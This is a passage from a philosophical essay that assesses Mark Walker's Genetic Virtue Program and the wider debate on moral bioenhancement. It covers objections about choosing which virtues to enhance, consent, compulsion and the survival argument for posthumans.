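Walker also considers the objection that the GVP would make virtue too easy. On this view, people with favourable genes would deserve less praise for becoming good, so a world without the GVP would be morally better. He answers with the example of identical twins, Jill and Lil, adopted at birth by different families. Jill grows up among vicious people in a society that cares little for virtue, while Lil's family and society go to extraordinary lengths to teach it. If the twins become equally virtuous, Jill seems to deserve more praise, but it would be absurd to conclude that we should stop teaching children to be good.

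The example shows that we should not withhold help from people just to keep their achievements impressive, but not that genes and schooling reduce credit equally. Lil had to understand her lessons and practise what she learned, so some of the work was hers, whereas a child does nothing to earn her genes. Because the twins are genetically identical, we also cannot use the case to decide how to judge people who differ in their genes.

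A better example for Walker would be two children with the same upbringing, one naturally gentle and the other hot-tempered. Nobody would wish a violent temper on the gentle child so that she had more to overcome. We may admire the hot-tempered child more if she learns to control herself, but this gives parents no reason to prefer hot-tempered children.

### Who chooses the virtues

A follower of Kant might want the program to remove every inclination that conflicts with duty rather than aim at virtue, and a utilitarian might want it to implant an overwhelming drive to maximise happiness. Walker replies in the draft that he proposes one way of improving people, which need not be the best. He also says the proposal doesn't commit anyone to virtue ethics, the theory that treats virtue as the basic ethical concept. Consequentialists can think of a virtue as a disposition to promote the good,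 and those who base ethics on duty can think of it as a disposition to do what is right. He adds in a note that researchers would have trouble finding people with Kant's perfectly dutiful will to study, and that a reliable disposition to maximise happiness looks much like the virtue of beneficence.

The GVP would also have to choose which virtues to promote. Walker says that parents already teach their children to be truthful, just and caring, and that he knows of no major ethical theorist whose list of virtues omits all three. But people who agree on these virtues may disagree about what they require, as in two of Walker's own examples, where your aunt asks whether you like her new dress and Nazis at the door ask whether you are hiding fugitives. A parent can teach a child to tell the truth and discuss the exceptions later, but GVP researchers would have to decide in advance whether someone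 who lies to spare her aunt's feelings counts as truthful. Their decision would affect which genes they found. Zhang and Yang (2025) object to "moral genetic enhancement" partly because they regard conflicts of value as inevitable in it.

Military courage is a harder case. In *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?*, Arnhart reports that Walker calls war evil and praises Gandhi's pacifism in his article. Walker says in the article that a pacifist can be courageous because he resists evil without violence. Arnhart asks why anyone would need to resist evil if the GVP had eliminated it. He also asks whether Walker really sees no virtue in soldiers who risk their lives for their countries, and whether parents who disagreed with Walker could choose to enhance military courage.

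Walker does not expect virtuous people to be helpless. In a passage of the article that Specker and colleagues quote, he says the fear that the wicked would exploit them assumes "that the virtuous are meek or compliant". But this doesn't settle whether they may fight. A country whose citizens would resist an invasion only by peaceful means relies heavily on its neighbours' good character, and parents could reasonably refuse to take that risk for their children.

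Arnhart thinks that if governments set the standards, the danger is "either the tyranny of a few or the tyranny of the majority". Walker favours a compromise in which, according to Specker and colleagues, parents would be free to choose which virtues to enhance but not to choose the corresponding vices. This protects parents from having to accept one official ideal. But somebody must still draw up the list of vices, and if that list included a readiness to kill in battle, a military family could not select for it. The compromise therefore only narrows Arnhart's question about who sets the standards.

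Arnhart describes a passage in Walker's article in which parents enhance their children to be truthful, just and caring, but moral reformers later persuade the parents that the true virtues are the opposite. The parents could then send the children to "remedial camps" to unlearn their good dispositions. Arnhart says this makes Walker sound like a moral relativist or nihilist, though he doubts that Walker is one. Walker may only have wanted to show that a genetic choice is not final. If so, the example helps him against Habermas, but it also implies that a determined effort to re-educate children could override their genes.

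In her Astrogator's Logs essay, Andreadis says that an optional program would create extreme inequality, and a compulsory one would require massive coercion and produce the human equivalent of a monoculture.

The inequality would probably matter less for virtue than for intelligence, because an honest child takes nothing from her neighbours and may benefit them, whereas a clever child may take a university place that another child wanted. According to Specker and colleagues, Walker worries in the article that enhanced people might discriminate against the rest, but he is not sure that moral enhancement would give them the same incentive as physical or cognitive enhancement. In the draft, he fears that hostility towards modified children might exclude them from the social life in which people learn virtue, and he accepts that this could be a reason not to proceed.

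The other half of the dilemma is more serious. Walker could point out that states already force children to go to school. But compulsory embryo selection would force women to take hormone injections and have their eggs removed, which is far more physically invasive than schooling. A voluntary program would avoid this but may do little to reduce evil. Bronstein, whom Specker and colleagues quote, doubts that genetic virtue would find "a willing public". Eberl and Ajibola (2025), in *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?*, say it might be impossible to reach the people who would benefit most from moral bioenhancement without deceiving or coercing them.

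### Is education a true parallel?

Education differs from genetic selection in that children can resist it and adults can revise it. A pupil can argue with her teacher, read other books and eventually reject what her parents taught her. Parents can also see that strictness is making a child secretive and try something else. They choose an embryo once, before they know anything about the child's character. (Robert Sparrow adds that teacher and pupil are moral equals in a way that engineer and embryo are not.)

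Nicholas Agar's reply in the forum makes the lack of revision more worrying. In a passage that Specker and colleagues quote, he warns that enhancement will probably make people less responsive to moral considerations that their enhancers dismiss. If parents wrongly think that loyalty to family matters more than fairness to strangers, and select for loyalty, their child will be less able to notice the mistake.

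Walker has a reasonable answer for the individual child. Nobody consents to her early upbringing, and an adult cannot go back and have a different one. Indoctrination can also leave people unable to appreciate certain reasons, and we oppose it without giving up on moral education. If genes only make some lessons easier, later teachers can still counter the genes' influence. But this answer weakens as the genetic effect grows, because the GVP would be less like an education that a person can outgrow if it reliably produced a certain character.

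The parallel is weaker for a whole society. A government can replace a bad curriculum within a few years. If a generation of parents selected for agreeableness and their children proved too obedient, like the subjects in Milgram's experiment, the trait would stay in the population for decades. With germline engineering, it could pass to their descendants.

Agar doubts that we need better moral judgment. Specker and colleagues quote him as saying that we already know poverty, climate change and terrorism are bad, and that we need more effort and perhaps greater non-moral abilities. Walker remarked in his rejoinder that the contributors had said surprisingly little about the program's overall aim of reducing evil. Agar's point does bear on that aim, but it is not a strong objection to the GVP, because caring is partly a matter of motivation, and people who cared more about the poor might make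 the effort Agar wants.

Agar later argued that strengthening particular moral capacities upsets the balance on which normal moral judgment depends. *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* replies that strength in one capacity need not make a person's judgment worse. That seems right in general, but strengthening caring does carry this danger. In Agar's example, more empathy can lead people to spare their families a small harm even when strangers suffer a greater one as a result. Parents can teach a child who favors family to think of strangers too, but the GVP would then depend on the moral education it was supposed to supplement.

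Bronstein's other trade-offs concern the child's own interests. In passages that Specker and colleagues quote, Bronstein asks what would happen if genes for virtue also raised the risk of cancer, diabetes, heart disease or depression. Experiments on people who cannot consent must benefit those people, and a lack of virtue is not a disease. Bronstein also objects that Walker's program puts benefits to others ahead of those to the child.

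The same complaint could be made about education. Teaching a toddler not to bite mainly benefits other toddlers, yet we do not think her parents have wronged her. Walker also says in the draft that many of us believe virtue is closely connected with how well our lives go, in which case the child would benefit too. But editing an embryo, unlike teaching a toddler, could raise the child's risk of cancer. Walker could call medical risk a contingent objection, as he does with cost, because safer techniques might remove it. Until they do, the risk is a good reason not to edit embryos for virtue, because the child would bear it while much of the benefit would go to other people.

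## The survival argument and the wider debate on moral enhancement

The medical risks of the GVP would be easier to accept if doing without it were more dangerous. Walker has two arguments that could support that claim. The first is the draft's fallback argument, that if people are going to enhance intelligence anyway, it is better to enhance virtue as well. He doesn't say why, and the reason may be only that virtue is worth having. The argument would be far more urgent if clever people without virtue endangered everyone else.

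The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that they are. Walker's draft is nearly five years older than their paper, but the resemblance does not show that they had read it. They restate their reasoning in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). Human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose members could affect only their immediate surroundings. In the mid-twentieth century a few states acquired weapons that could destroy the world, and in this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do so by means such as biological weapons or nanotechnology. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to destroy the world, a huge population will include some of them. Cognitive enhancement increases the danger in one respect, because it speeds up the science that makes such weapons possible.

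They add that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. A person stays alive only while all the conditions she needs to live are met, so removing any one of them is enough to kill her.

John Harris drew the opposite conclusion, that cognitive enhancement is our best defence against disaster. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that putting moral enhancement first would threaten the development of moral enhancement itself. Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris that they never proposed putting cognitive enhancement on hold. Like Walker, they want both, because the search for moral enhancement may need the faster science that cleverer people would produce.

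Parents who selected embryos for both intelligence and virtue would have to give up some of the intelligence they could have gained by selecting for it alone. On Persson and Savulescu's view this compromise is almost an advantage, because the children would be a little less clever as well as a little kinder.

### "Ship of Fools"

Walker makes his second, much bolder argument in "Ship of Fools", an essay for the online magazine The Global Spiral. It was out by February 2009, when First Things' *saving humanity one chip at a time* (2009) quoted its opening, so it came after Persson and Savulescu's paper and some months before Walker's article on the GVP. He defends the creation of posthumans, beings so changed by technology that they would form a new genus. He admits that this may be "a very dangerous social experiment", but thinks not trying is even more dangerous, because a future with only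 humans in it will probably end in extinction.

Walker compares three policies, and Verdoux (2009) quotes his discussion of them at length in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*. One is to keep developing new technologies but leave human nature alone. Walker objects that the tools biologists develop for peaceful purposes could also end civilisation, and that Francis Fukuyama, a well-known opponent of altering human nature, has no plan for dealing with this.

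Another policy is to give up the dangerous technologies. Walker says that for genetic engineering, this would mean destroying the tools and the knowledge worldwide. He compares it to Prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment for brewing were everywhere. Few countries with advanced biotechnology would give up the technology without good assurances that all the others would too.

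Walker's case for the remaining option, creating posthumans, depends on two premises. The first is that posthumans could do little more harm than humans will soon be able to do, since we have "almost hit the wall in our capacity for evil". The second is that our fears about new technology amount to fears of stupidity and viciousness, so the best leaders for dangerous times would be the brightest and most virtuous.

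The premise about harm concerns only how bad the worst outcome could be, and perhaps nothing is much worse than the end of civilisation. But risk also depends on likelihood, and a malicious posthuman might succeed in making a virus where a human terrorist would fail. A reply in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, questions whether we are near the limit of possible harm. Neuroscience may open up new ways to inflict pain and degradation, and some transhumanists want to re-engineer nature as well as people.

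The same reply accuses Walker of something close to a tautology: if the project produces smarter and more virtuous beings, then they will do smarter and more virtuous things. This is only half fair. Walker calls the project dangerous, so he isn't assuming that it must succeed, and a gamble can be worth taking if the alternatives are bad enough. But the odds then matter a great deal. Suppose that civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving with humans alone, 90% with virtuous posthumans and 20% with clever but vicious ones. If q is the chance that the posthumans turn out virtuous, creating them is the better bet only if:

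0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.5

That requires q to be above about 43%. These figures are invented, but any version of the argument needs a threshold of this kind, and nobody knows how to estimate q for beings that don't yet exist.

The New Atlantis reply also questions whether we would recognise posthuman virtue as virtue, since a cat sees no kindness in an owner who feeds her less than she would like. This is a serious problem for creating a new genus, but it barely applies to the GVP, which would start from the genes of people we already recognise as virtuous. However, the resulting children would be ordinary human beings who found it slightly easier to be good, not the posthumans on whom Walker pins his hopes in the essay. A reader who commented on the reply also objected that the most intelligent, wise and good people do not run the world today, so Walker would have to explain why they would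 be more likely to if we had engineered them.

Verdoux supports Walker's conclusion without sharing the usual transhumanist belief in progress. Verdoux counts one or two kinds of threat to the survival of intelligent life before 1945 and 23 today, nearly all of them products of technology. Verdoux accepts that pursuing enhancement will make self-destruction more likely, but thinks the alternatives would make it even more likely, partly because bans would drive research underground into the hands of amateurs. Verdoux calls this position "rational capitulationism".

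An argument by elimination fails if it leaves out a good option. States can restrict the most dangerous materials and experiments without giving up a whole technology, as they already try to do with plutonium. Verdoux mentions in a note that the futurist Ray Kurzweil favours this kind of "fine-grained" relinquishment, but does not include it among the alternatives the paper compares.

Verdoux's support also does little to help the GVP. Verdoux thinks a major obstacle to avoiding catastrophe is that we understand too little, and so recommends cognitive enhancement, mentioning Walker's remark about virtuous leaders only in a note. Persson and Savulescu think cognitive enhancement alone would add to the danger.

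### What survival would require of the GVP

Neither side of this exchange says much about timing, which matters especially for a program that works on embryos. Even if every child born from tomorrow came from a selected embryo, the first would take 20 years to reach adulthood. Selected people would need another 30 years to make up half of the adult population, if there are about as many adults at each age from 20 to 80. Verdoux cites Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that intelligent life will not survive the century. If the risk is the same every year, that implies a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years. The GVP would therefore come too late for more than half of the danger, and finding the genes would delay it further. It would do better if the danger is still growing, as Verdoux believes, because more of it would then fall in the later decades.

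The program would also have to affect the few people who might want to kill everyone else. This helps Walker's case more than one might expect, because a small shift in average caring can remove more than half of the extreme cases. Suppose that these people are more than four standard deviations below the average in caring, and that caring follows a normal distribution. There would then be about 32 of them in every million people, or roughly 250,000 in a world of eight billion. If everybody gained the 0.19 standard deviations that parents could now expect from choosing among ten embryos, the number would fall to about 14 in a million, or 110,000, provided that the scores work as well at the extremes as they do in the middle.

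How much safer this would make us depends on how common successful attacks would otherwise be. If we would otherwise expect 0.1 successful attacks over some period, the chance of at least one would fall from about 10% to 4%, but with five expected, it would fall only from 99% to 89%.

These figures assume that every family takes part. If only one in a hundred did, the number of dangerous people would fall by about 0.6%, and probably by less, since callous parents may be the least interested in having caring children. In their review, Specker and colleagues quote Persson and Savulescu as saying in 2008 that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least inclined to use them. The review also cites a survey in which people were most reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to themselves,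 such as empathy and kindness.

So the survival argument, unlike Walker's ordinary case for the GVP, creates pressure for compulsion. This strengthens Sprinkle's warning in the forum that the eugenics movement was also "avowed to be a progressive movement". Bronstein similarly compared Walker's plan to the grand social planning of the twentieth century, with its confidence, focus on the future and neglect of political realities. Walker can answer that he would leave parents a choice, but a voluntary program is unlikely to reach enough people to prevent a catastrophe.

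Much of the danger doesn't come from unusually wicked people. Persson and Savulescu agree with Harris that incompetence is also a threat, and the philosopher David Wasserman, cited by Specker and colleagues, warns against underestimating the role of defective institutions. Selecting embryos for caring would do little about a careless laboratory or a faulty chain of command.

### Other targets and other means

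Drugs could work much sooner than genetic changes because they act on people who are already adults. Thomas Douglas has this kind of case in mind in *Moral Enhancement* (2008), where he sets out to refute the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. He does not aim at virtue. On his definition, people morally enhance themselves if they change themselves in a way that can reasonably be expected to give them better motives overall. He would do this by weakening what he calls "counter-moral emotions", and his two examples are aversion to certain racial groups and impulsive aggression.

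Philosophers disagree about whether good motives consist in sympathy, correct reasoning or a mixture of the two. Racial aversion can interfere with all of these, by limiting a person's sympathy for members of the group and by biasing her judgment of their claims. Douglas can therefore call weakening the aversion an improvement without deciding which theory is right. GVP researchers can't stay neutral in this way, because they must say what a caring person does before they can look for genes. But whether it is good to weaken the motives Douglas targets also depends on circumstances. He admits that impulsive aggression may be exactly what is required when someone attacks a stranger in the street.

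Douglas tests his view on an imaginary adult called Smith, who, for the best possible reasons, freely takes a pill with no side effects. Because Smith chooses for himself, the case avoids the objections about consent raised against the GVP. But voluntary enhancement is almost no use against catastrophe, because someone who wants to release a plague will not take the pill.

Douglas also asks whether one person's better motives might tempt others to behave worse. He imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who have agreed to limit their catch so that the stock can recover. Jim cares only about his own payoff. If he knows that Jack will break the agreement, he keeps to it, because that gets him 5 rather than 1. If he knows that Jack will keep to it, he breaks it, because that gets him 11 rather than 10. Jack's honesty therefore leads Jim to cheat. In a second case, Sam is equally selfish but has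 slightly different payoffs. If his partner cheats, he gets 5 by cheating and 1 by cooperating, but if she cooperates, he gets 9 by cheating and 10 by cooperating, so her honesty leads him to cooperate.

Douglas concludes that moral enhancement probably would not increase free-riding overall. That seems a reasonable guess, though we cannot tell from the two examples which situation is more common. Countries may well be in Jim's position. John Shook, whom Specker and colleagues quote, expects each country to refuse moral enhancement until worse countries have gone first.

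Persson and Savulescu's targets are closer to Walker's. They want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice or fairness, which nearly match Walker's virtues of caring and justice, but they leave out truthfulness. They would accept any safe biological means, including drugs, surgery and genetic methods, and they admit that all of these need much more research.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Robert Sparrow doubts that such changes should be called moral enhancement. He argues that the label presupposes a contested account of what it is to act morally, and that it implies alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can also make people more moral. This argument also counts against Walker's behaviourist condition, though the good mood alcohol produces is temporary and Walker requires a lasting disposition.

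Procreative altruism, a principle that Douglas and Katrien Devolder proposed in 2013, brings the debate back to genes. It is one of several principles about which embryo parents should select. Under *procreative beneficence*, an earlier principle of Savulescu's, parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* describes procreative altruism as the principle that parents should promote the well-being of others. Embryo selection is one of Walker's two techniques, but procreative altruism applies it to more traits than virtues. A kind child would qualify, but so might a child with a talent for medical research or one who was unlikely to spread infections.

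The principle also directly addresses Bronstein's complaint about the GVP, since it explicitly includes the benefit to other people among the things parents should consider. *Great minds think different* assumes both principles and explores what they imply for selecting and editing psychological traits. The two principles can conflict, because the most generous child a couple could have may not be the happiest.

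Any of these methods could be misused. Douglas warns that if we develop moral enhancement, we may be unable to stop people from using it to make themselves or others more selfish. This is awkward for Walker, whose compromise in the 2009 article would let parents choose virtues but not vices. His fallback argument assumes that a ban on genetic enhancement may be unenforceable. If so, a ban on selecting for ruthlessness may be too.

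According to Specker and colleagues, Sparrow worries in his paper on egalitarianism (2014) that morally enhanced people would gain important advantages, such as exclusive access to social and political institutions, which would create or deepen inequality. In "Ship of Fools" Walker comes close to recommending such access when he names posthumans as the best candidates to lead civilisation. An honest neighbour may do me no harm, but I lose something important if people come to think that only the enhanced can be trusted with public office. At the effect sizes now in prospect, many enhanced people would be less caring than their unselected neighbours, so there would be no good reason to treat the enhanced differently. Voters and employers might still do so if they put too much faith in the label.

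### Walker's place in the debate

Specker and colleagues date the debate on moral bioenhancement from 2008 and call Douglas's paper the first article on the subject. Walker had presented the GVP in Toronto four years earlier and had drafted it before that, but he did not publish a journal article on it until after the debate had begun. In a 2008 paper, H. S. Faust also asked whether we should select for genetic moral enhancement, using a thought experiment about an imaginary set of gene variants called MoralKinder.

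In their review, Specker and colleagues cite Walker's 2009 article as a source of arguments, especially the claim that humans are evil by nature and the companions in innocence argument. They also use the GVP as a cautionary example of the debate's lack of scientific scrutiny, which they find "particularly striking" where writers propose genetic screening or modification. They think it highly unlikely that anyone will reliably engineer virtues even in the distant future, and would rather philosophers discussed treatments for people with moral pathologies such as psychopathy.

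Part of this criticism does not apply to Walker. He expected many genes, some of them interchangeable, to underlie morality, whereas the reviewers call it misguided to expect a single gene or a single combination of genes to do so. Their doubts about reliable engineering have held up better, since geneticists have found many relevant variants but can still predict very little about a particular child. The reviewers' preferred topic also overlaps with some of his evidence, because he used antisocial personality disorder to argue that truthfulness has a genetic component.

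Eight years later, Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, described the debate as extremely polarised, with still no consensus about any relevant aspect. Some of the debate has moved to drugs that already exist. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, the protocol for a review of the ethical arguments, begins with an idea that is also central to Douglas's paper, that objections to enhancement as unfair or harmful to others look weak if it makes people treat others better.

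Philosophers still discuss genetic moral enhancement, including Zhang and Yang (2025) and Xu and Lockhart (2026). Xu and Lockhart reach a position close to the restrained version of Walker's proposal, but they start from the work of much earlier philosophers, so the agreement is not evidence that Walker influenced them.
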